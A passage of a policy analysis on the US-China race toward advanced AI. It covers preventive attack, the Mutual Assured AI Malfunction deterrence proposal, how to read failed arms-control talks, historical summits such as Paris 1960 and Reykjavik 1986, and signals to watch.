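If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of gaining the advantage, sabotage and cyberattacks are worthwhile but a missile strike is not. If its chance is only 10 per cent, none of these attacks is worthwhile. But a leader who thought losing the race would be three times as bad as assumed here would value the missile strike at 90 when the rival's chance is 50 per cent, and would launch it.

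The decision therefore depends heavily on beliefs that nobody can test beforehand. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after the appearance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a big advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Discussing similar research, the newsletter Import AI points out that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, though few people would want to withhold that information from them.

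The country in the lead may be more likely to attack than the one behind. In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely overall, but that a country is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One possible reason is that a country that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might expect its AI to help it win, while a country that was behind would have to risk war based on a forecast. If they are right, China may have as much reason to worry about a preventive attack as the United States does.

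### How decisive would the advantage be?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. It might find every enemy submarine and missile launcher, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through. Either would remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

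James Fearon, who analysed the commitment problem in 1995, doubts that a race to superintelligence would invite a preventive attack. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he cites North Korea, which has a tiny economy but enough nuclear weapons to make an invasion far too dangerous. The United States has not been able to make North Korea give up those weapons. Fearon therefore thinks that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer or bully another.

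He also expects countermeasures to defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, though he warns that they could be costly and create new dangers. A country could disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, use decoys, or choose its submarines' routes at random so that no intelligence could predict them. If it feared that AI could detect submarines in the oceans, it could even put them in a large lake. The attacker would have to get thousands of steps right without a rehearsal. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only about 37 per cent.

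Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They add that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but worries more about the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

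Fearon has the stronger argument about the next few years, because a superintelligence would still need factories, sensors and trained crews to carry out its plans. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, similarly concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. Nobody can be as confident about the longer term, which is what leaders who fear a permanent disadvantage will be thinking about.

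### Shorter forecasts

The Perry World House collection includes widely differing forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, expected it much sooner than Karl Mueller of RAND or Sarah Kreps of Cornell University did. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecast in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
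|---|---|---|
| 2,778 experts in a survey cited by Rendall and colleagues | 2023 | Even odds by 2047 that AI can outperform people at nearly all tasks |
| Kreps | 2025 | Full AGI in 15 to 30 years |
| Mueller | 2025 | No AGI before the 2030s |
| Brundage | 2025 | By the end of 2027, AI does nearly all valuable computer work better and more cheaply |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 |

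The last forecast matters most for preventive attack, because AI that can do AI research could speed up its own improvement. If it made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A government that was slightly behind could fall too far behind to catch up before it decided how to respond.

AI has already sped up research somewhat. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. METR had access to internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A Chinese intelligence officer would normally have to judge the same acceleration with much less information.

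Kreps nevertheless thinks that faster progress could be safer if rivals can track it. She thinks the dangerous period is before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far others have got. Brundage thinks speed encourages developers to cut corners and makes crises more likely. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but METR's experience suggests that companies become more secretive as their research gets faster.

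### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They think governments would try to stop a rival headed for dominance, and they propose using that threat as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each state expects others to sabotage any project meant to give it sole control of superintelligence, so none starts one.

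The threatened sabotage gets more severe by steps:

| Step | What the saboteur does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns what the rival is building, where, and how far it has got |
| Covert sabotage | Uses hackers or insiders to corrupt a model or its training data, so that it performs badly |
| Open cyberattack | Disables a data center's cooling or power supply |
| Strike on data centers | Destroys the buildings and chips with missiles or bombs |
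| Wider threats | Threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the early steps would be enough and treat strikes as a last resort. They suggest building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want rivals to make the steps clear to each other in advance and to use inspections to show that a project is not a bid for dominance.

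Governments have sabotaged other countries' nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Germany's programme in the Second World War and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. These precedents suggest that governments will try sabotage, but not that it works for long. North Korea already had a few bombs when the cyberattacks began, and it went on to build more. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

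### Would the threat deter anyone?

Michael Mazarr of RAND raises several objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, some of which first appeared in an essay he wrote with two colleagues. One is that there is no obvious point at which to attack. He expects each side to watch the other with growing suspicion, and he fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

A supporter could answer that the line should be drawn at fully automated AI research, in which no human takes part. This would be a difference in kind, which Schelling thought was the sort of limit rivals could recognise most easily. But from outside, a laboratory whose AI writes nearly all its code and runs most of its experiments looks much the same as one that has removed the last human. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is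 harder than supporters of MAIM admit.

Another objection is that there are too many targets. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A developer can also keep copies of a model elsewhere and resume training after an attack. MAIM's supporters can reply that a saboteur does not need to destroy a whole industry, since delaying the few largest projects might be enough. But delay is enough only if the saboteur can use it to catch up or to get an agreement. Otherwise it would have to attack again when the projects recovered.

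Retaliation is the main reason to doubt the later steps. Mueller observes that a country losing the race might gladly accept an attack on its own data centers if it could destroy the leader's more valuable ones. To deter this, the leader would have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind, which makes escalation more likely. The victim of covert sabotage may not know who did it, or whether anyone did, so it may punish the wrong country or no one.

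Better security at AI laboratories could increase the risk of a preventive attack. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to a race, but warn that if laboratories learned to resist hackers and spies, missiles would be the only threat left. American companies still have good reasons to improve their security, such as keeping criminals from stealing their models.

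Progress could also be too fast or too gradual for deterrence under MAIM to work. If it is very fast, the leader may reach superintelligence before anyone attacks and then use it to block any attack. If it is gradual, as Mazarr expects, superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and no single step would seem worth a war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy, so the sensible course is to make the threats more predictable. This is a fair point about espionage and covert sabotage, which governments already practise, but it does not show that the result would be stable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that it would be.

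### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, but the two concepts work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side must not do | Attack with nuclear weapons | Seek dominance through AI |
| How clear a breach is | Usually very clear | Often a matter of judgment |
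| When the other side responds | After the attack | Before the rival gets its advantage |
| What keeps the threat believable | Weapons that survive an attack | AI projects that stay vulnerable |
| Cost of carrying out the threat | Probably national ruin | Small for covert sabotage, possibly nuclear war for strikes |
| What a false alarm could cause | Nuclear war | Sabotage of a harmless project, and perhaps retaliation |
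| How long one response lasts | Neither country may recover | Until the project recovers |

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War was stable because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first. Submarines that can survive an attack make a nuclear rival less tempted to strike, but data centers that can survive sabotage weaken MAIM.

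His criticism applies best to strikes on data centers. At the lower steps, MAIM looks more like the two countries' constant hacking of each other, which hasn't led to war, than like nuclear deterrence. Sabotage that stayed at that level would be less dangerous but would probably also deter less.

### Does China expect a decisive advantage?

A Chinese preventive attack would make sense only if Chinese leaders believed that American superintelligence would leave them helpless. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that they do not believe this. Chinese experts tend to see the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that China might be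 content to let the Americans reach superintelligence first, copy what they did, and then put it to better use. In that case, sabotage would also hurt China by damaging the research it hoped to steal.

These are mostly American readings of Chinese views, and the PLA may privately take the danger more seriously. American leaders also keep telling Beijing that winning at AI would bring a real advantage. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they warn the United States against provoking it into doing so.

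An episode in September 2026 showed how easily talk of prevention could give China a reason to prepare for an attack. Stokes had recommended an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. According to the French technology site Developpez, he called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. But Wilkins (2026) put the strikes in the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and Chinese media also emphasised them. A headline on China.com called the idea extremely reckless. The headline of a Sina video report, which included comments by the Shanghai AI researcher Peng Jiahao, attributed the talk of attacks to American anxiety. Neither response shows that Chinese experts expect AGI to bring a decisive advantage, but Chinese officials who had never planned to protect data centers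 from missiles now have a reason to do so.

### What an agreement would change

The two governments could make it clearer which projects should cause alarm by agreeing on thresholds, such as fully automated AI research or a training run above a certain size. Brundage sees a critical difference between threatening a country that has broken a defined safety standard and attacking one because no standard exists. He would start with milder penalties, such as cutting off chips or raising tariffs, and keep force for extreme cases. Such enforcement would be awkward between two great powers because each would be judging its rival, but a government accused of a breach would at least know how to end the breach.

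Advance notice of large projects would reassure a government that overestimated the danger. In the model above, if notice lowered Beijing's estimate of the danger from 50 to 10 per cent, even covert sabotage would no longer be worthwhile. But a saboteur could also use the notice to find targets. The two governments could limit this risk by disclosing a project's size and purpose but not its software or security arrangements.

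They would also need a way to ask about accidents. Cooling systems and training runs sometimes fail by accident, but a government that expected sabotage might suspect it each time. The AI incident channel could carry such questions, although neither government's September text mentions sabotage.

Assurances about how the United States would use advanced AI would directly address China's fear of losing the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use the technology to trample them. If China came to believe that losing the race would mean a loss of 30 instead of 100, none of the attacks in the model would be worthwhile, even with a 50% chance of American success. The commitment problem makes such assurances hard to believe, but the paper argues that they only need to last until the strategic situation changes, for instance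 because the rival has caught up. The White House's stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance makes them even less credible.

Mazarr would add a formal promise by each country not to attack the other's AI projects, but he admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. A more ambitious agreement would stop both sides from building superintelligence at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model to show that a moratorium can serve a country's own interest once the expected harm from losing control of a superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. The paper finds limited room for a moratorium at present, but some signs of change. A moratorium would remove the reason for a preventive attack as long as it held, though a government that suspected a secret project would have that reason again.

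Each country could also make an attack less tempting without the other's consent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that it can survive no matter who reaches AGI first. Mazarr likewise recommends dispersing data centers, hardening them and building in spare capacity. Under MAIM, though, a rival might see these precautions as the start of a bid for dominance, and might attack before the work was finished.

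## What would a failure to agree tell us?

Whether a government races, sabotages or holds back depends on what it believes about its rival, and failed talks are some of the most visible evidence it gets. But for a failure to be evidence that the rival refuses to be bound, talks with a willing rival must be less likely to fail. Many talks between the United States and China would probably fail whether or not the rival was willing.

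### How much one refusal reveals

Call a rival willing if it would accept a limit and keep it for as long as the other side did. Suppose Washington starts with even odds that Beijing is willing and proposes an ambitious treaty. Treaties like this fail 70 per cent of the time even with a willing rival, because the two sides cannot agree on inspections or a legislature objects. With an unwilling rival they fail 95 per cent of the time. All these figures are illustrative. After a failure, the chance that Beijing is willing is:

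0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

Now suppose Washington instead proposes a hotline, which would require little of either side. Suppose also that a willing rival would refuse it 10 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 60 per cent.

| What happens | Chance with a willing rival | Chance with an unwilling rival | Chance that the rival is willing, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
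| The treaty fails | 70% | 95% | 42% |
| The treaty succeeds | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| The rival refuses the hotline | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| The rival accepts the hotline | 90% | 40% | 69% |

A failed treaty is only weak evidence that a rival is unwilling to cooperate, but a refused hotline is strong evidence, because a willing rival has few reasons to turn down such a small commitment. Washington would have to see about six treaties fail to learn as much as it would from one refused hotline, and that assumes the six failed for unrelated reasons. If all six failed because nobody could inspect data centers, the last five would add almost no evidence.

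What people should conclude from a failure also depends on their starting odds. Rick Scott, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said before the Shenzhen summit that Xi and Putin were "a bunch of liars", according to *Dems express 'points of anxiety' over Trump's summit with Putin and Xi* (Bennett, 2026). He was glad Trump was trying but expected nothing good to come of it. Someone who starts with a 5 per cent chance that Beijing is willing would lower it only to about 4 per cent after a failed treaty. An optimist who starts at 90 per cent would still be at 60 per cent after a refused hotline, so the two could go on disagreeing after watching the same talks for years.

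Weak evidence can still change a decision. In the Stag Hunt version of the AI race, holding back makes sense only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. A government that initially put that chance at 55 per cent would lower its estimate to 47 per cent after the treaty failed, and would start racing. Proposing a treaty that is almost sure to fail therefore carries some risk, even though its failure reveals little.

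The hotline test also becomes less reliable once governments know about it. An unwilling government could accept the hotline because it knew how others would interpret a refusal, then never answer it. Jervis, the theorist of the security dilemma, distinguished in a 1970 book between signals, which a dishonest government can send as easily as an honest one, and indices, which are hard to fake. Agreeing to a hotline is a signal, while answering it at any hour with accurate information is much closer to an index.

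### Reading different kinds of failure

A refusal to talk means different things on different subjects. China's refusal to discuss nuclear cuts is weak evidence about its intentions, since almost any government with 620 warheads would hesitate to bargain with two that have thousands. Its refusal to answer emergency calls is stronger evidence, because it would give up so little by answering.

Beijing can apply the same test to Washington. In February 2026 the Trump administration declined to endorse a non-binding statement on military AI, though endorsing it would have required almost nothing of the United States. But Trump's officials object to most international texts, so they might have declined even if they were willing to accept a limit agreed with China alone.

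When governments agree on words and do nothing, the main evidence of whether they are willing to act is how long the inaction lasts. In early December 2026, the promise of an AI incident channel was about ten weeks old. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a willing government would still have nothing to show at that stage 60 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one 80 per cent. If we began with even odds that a government was willing, the chance would fall to 43 per cent. If there were still no working channel after a year, the figures might be 15 and 70 per cent, and the chance would fall from even odds to 18 per cent.

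A government that openly withdraws from an agreement, with the required notice, shows that it no longer wants the limit. Secret cheating is a worse sign, because it suggests that the government may never have meant to keep its word and that its other promises need checking.

The Shenzhen summit on 19 November was a poor test of China's intentions. Trump's critics complain that he does not prepare the ground for such meetings, and the three leaders met for less than 90 minutes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's personalised diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit* (2026). An unprepared summit might fail to produce arms control talks 95 per cent of the time with willing rivals and 99 per cent with unwilling ones. On those figures, someone who had put the chance that China was willing at 50 per cent should have lowered it only to 49 per cent after the summit failed.

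### Six explanations for a failure

Hostile intent is only one reason for talks to fail. The others predict different behaviour afterwards.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | The rival raises a new objection whenever the other side meets an old one, and prepares to use force | It gives up something it would need for an attack |
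| Distrust | It asks for guarantees and prefers small, reversible steps | It refuses small steps too |
| A problem of checking | Experts share the aim but argue about inspection | It also refuses limits that satellites could check |
| Domestic politics | Officials make progress in private, and leaders wait for an election or party congress | The refusal outlasts the vote |
| A bargaining tactic | The refusal comes with a price and softens near a deadline | The other side pays and nothing changes |
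| Bad timing | Talks resume within months of the incident that stopped them | The delay outlasts its cause |

Hostile intent and distrust are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because frightened and aggressive governments both arm themselves and keep secrets. The most useful test is to remove the obstacle the rival complains about, if that can be done safely. A distrustful government that wanted better inspections should move toward agreement when it gets them, while a hostile one will find another objection. The test works less well on a skilled bargainer, who may also ask for more after each concession, at least until a deadline is close.

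Several explanations can fit the same event. Trump's administration approved an $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025, but a second package worth about $14 billion has stalled. In AsiaOne's *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026), Taiwanese defence scholar Kuo Yu-jen attributed the delays to production rather than politics. He said the United States cannot make the missiles fast enough because its own forces are firing some of the same types in the war with Iran. Other analysts thought Washington might wait because Trump and Xi had more meetings ahead, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026). Trump said in May, after meeting Xi in Beijing, that he was holding the package in abeyance, according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

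The shortage is real, but it explains late deliveries better than it explains a missing approval. Washington already has a backlog of almost $30 billion in Taiwanese orders, so it evidently approves sales long before it can fill them. Trump's words suggest the reason is bargaining or timing. If it is timing, he should decide fairly soon after he sees Xi at the G20 summit in mid-December. If he is bargaining, he will probably keep the package on hold for as long as he wants something from Beijing.

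Talks can also fail for several reasons at once. An American president might distrust China, have no way to check its promises, and face a hostile Senate. Removing just one of these obstacles would not produce an agreement, and Chinese officials who saw the talks fail again could wrongly conclude that the one removed had been an excuse.

### Paris, 1960

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union. President Dwight Eisenhower and Khrushchev were due to meet the British and French leaders in Paris two weeks later to discuss Berlin and disarmament. The US government first claimed the plane had been studying the weather, but Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive. In Paris he demanded that Eisenhower condemn the flights and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped and would not resume, but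 he refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed before the leaders had discussed anything else.

Eisenhower told Americans on 25 May that Moscow had apparently decided, before its delegation left for Paris, that the meeting would achieve nothing. On this reading, the plane was a pretext, and Khrushchev had given up on getting what he wanted over Berlin. Others blamed the flight itself, or thought Khrushchev had to look tough because he had angered his generals in January by announcing large army cuts.

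Some evidence available that same week suggested that the summit failed because of bad timing. Khrushchev proposed holding it six to eight months later, when the United States would have a new president. He then said in East Berlin that he would leave Berlin's status alone until that meeting. He would have been unlikely to postpone a crisis over Berlin if he had broken up the summit to force one.

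Later events gave both camps evidence. Khrushchev's meeting with President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961 went badly, and within three months East Germany had built the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear tests. The Cuban missile crisis followed a year later. Yet talks on a test ban had continued in Geneva after the collapse in Paris, and in August 1963, with Khrushchev still in power, the Soviet Union signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on how to inspect them. So part of what had looked like unwillingness was a problem of verification. But anyone who had dismissed the 1960 failure as bad timing would have underestimated the danger of the next two years.

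### Reykjavik, 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to a far larger bargain. They discussed halving their long-range nuclear forces, removing medium-range missiles from Europe and eventually abolishing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

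Many observers thought the meeting was a disaster. Secretary of State George Shultz looked exhausted and disappointed when he spoke to reporters, and *Time* magazine ran "No Deal" on its cover. Gorbachev was more cheerful in public and called the meeting a breakthrough. His description turned out to be closer to the truth, though most people had reason to take it for propaganda.

In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any agreement on medium-range missiles wait for one on the missile shield. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from internal exile, had publicly urged him to do so that month. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December, less than 14 months after Reykjavik. It banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them under inspection.

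At Reykjavik, the two sides had settled a great deal before the talks failed, and the only large dispute left was over a system that did not yet exist. They had discussed specific numbers, including a limit of 100 medium-range warheads each outside Europe, and Gorbachev had accepted inspections in principle. An unwilling government would have had little reason to negotiate such details and reveal how far it would go.

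By that measure Shenzhen looks much less promising. Nobody has published a draft treaty, and the only public number is the cut of 2,000 American warheads that Trump says the Chinese asked about. Shenzhen also compares poorly with the later Reagan-Gorbachev summit in 1987, where they signed the INF Treaty. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, noted that their statement at least named Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were fighting. The Shenzhen declaration mentions no ongoing war.

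People remember Paris and Reykjavik partly because agreements came later, so the two cases are biased toward failed talks that ended well. In November 1941, talks between Japan and the United States were failing because the two governments wanted incompatible things. Japanese diplomats were still negotiating in Washington when the fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor put to sea, which shows that continued meetings can be as misleading as a breakdown. The fleet's departure was better evidence of what Japan would do next than anything its diplomats said.

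### What allies and critics would hear

Audiences beyond Washington and Beijing would also draw conclusions from a failure. They may care less about whether China can be held to an agreement than about what the United States would give up to get one.

A deal can alarm US allies more than no deal. After Reykjavik, British prime minister Margaret Thatcher was horrified to learn how close Reagan had come to giving up the missiles that protected Western Europe. She flew to see him a month later to get a public commitment to nuclear deterrence. Japan and South Korea could react similarly if Trump gave China a promise about nuclear weapons without consulting them. They would also notice what a deal left out. The Shenzhen declaration includes a promise to work against the spread of nuclear weapons but does not mention North Korea, as Euronews' *Trump leaves China without meeting North Korea's Kim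 Jong-un* (2026) pointed out.

European reactions to Shenzhen followed this pattern, and the lack of a bargain evidently came as something of a relief. Before the summit, allies had worried that Trump would stray from nuclear weapons into other subjects, according to *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026). European leaders met in Berlin on the day of the summit to support Ukraine. They were angry that Trump had called Putin a friend and that Europe had no seat at the summit, AsiaOne reported. Some Russians had compared the summit to Yalta, where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union shaped the postwar order in 1945. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the summit "first and foremost a photo op". Two days later, the headline of Euronews' *Off the Record* (2026) described Europe as shrugging at a "Yalta knockoff" that had flopped.

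An agreement can also send signals, even if it is nearly empty. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters that Putin had escaped his "pariah status" merely by taking part. Eyal thought the most interesting passage was the one defending the immunity of state officials from international courts, which he summed up as "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." A government in Jakarta or Nairobi might draw the same conclusion from a private US-China deal on AI. If the two countries failed to agree, smaller states would have more reason to press for rules at the UN, but also more reason to fear having to choose between American and Chinese systems.

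In the United States, reactions divided mostly by party. Democrats said Trump's September summit with Xi lacked substance, according to Dunya News' *US Democrats criticize lavish Trump-Xi summit as lacking substance* (2026). Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the Shenzhen meeting "a historic embarrassment" and a betrayal. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, questioned what it had accomplished and worried about alliances in an interview for *Top House Democrat questions what Trump accomplished in Xi-Putin summit* (Martínez, 2026). The White House responded that the trip showed how much other leaders respect Trump.

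Before the summit, Schumer wanted Trump to start enforcing the new chip rules at once and to spend the trip getting allies to help restrict China's access to AI technology, Bennett reported. Chinese officials will probably learn more from this than from the summit's text. Those who doubted that an American promise on chips would survive a Democratic Congress could cite Schumer's position and turn down an offer from Trump for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the changing politics in Washington, the chip rules and the unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations.

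In Taiwan, people read the summits mainly for hints about whether the United States would still help them. Polls over the past five years have found the public about evenly split on whether American troops would come if China invaded. After the September summit, the political scientist Wang Hung-jen said many of the things people had feared had not happened. Other scholars preferred to wait for Washington's later actions, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump-Xi summit leaves Taiwan questions open* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to a Xinhua report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). Beijing had wanted him to say that he opposes it. Trump's ambassador to China had used the milder wording in September while insisting that policy had not changed. But Hsiao Hsu-tsen, a vice-chairman of the opposition Kuomintang,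 took the wording as a sign that Washington and Beijing increasingly agree about the island, China News Service reported.

A failure to agree on AI or nuclear weapons could reassure Taiwanese who fear that Trump would betray them to get a deal, but it would worry those who think a war is more likely to start by accident. The Taiwanese government may want the US and China to have a good hotline but not to bargain over Taiwan without its involvement.

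AI laboratories would have a more practical interest, because a manager deciding whether to delay a model must guess whether competitors will do the same. If official talks collapsed, American and Chinese developers would have less reason to expect a common rule, and anyone inside a company who argued for waiting would have a harder case to make. Investors might draw the same conclusion and pay for more chips. These reactions could cause the race that the failure seemed to predict, even if both governments had been willing to agree and the talks had broken down over inspections. The effect is probably modest while the talks cover only incidents and testing methods, since few companies are counting on them. It would be much larger if the governments had spent a year negotiating a cap and then given up.

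### Signs to watch

The most informative events are cheap for a willing government and awkward for an unwilling one. In roughly descending order of value, they are:

- **Answered calls.** After the next collision or AI incident, does someone with authority answer within hours?
- **Talks that survive a quarrel.** If Trump approves the Taiwan arms package, does China keep the military and AI channels open?
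- **A staffed AI incident channel.** Have both governments named the offices that run it, and do they exchange test messages?
- **Meetings with specialists.** Does the AI Dialogue meet under named officials, compare actual testing methods and set its next date?
- **A second account of the Shenzhen understanding.** Does Beijing repeat the rule on military AI, or does either army publish an order that applies it?
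- **A signed military memorandum.** Do the two defence ministries sign the text on crisis communications that they promised in September?
- **A delegation for the nuclear dialogue.** Do the three governments appoint people who know about weapons, and does anyone propose a number?
- **A published action plan.** Does the plan that Trump and Xi promised in Shenzhen appear, and does it mention AI?
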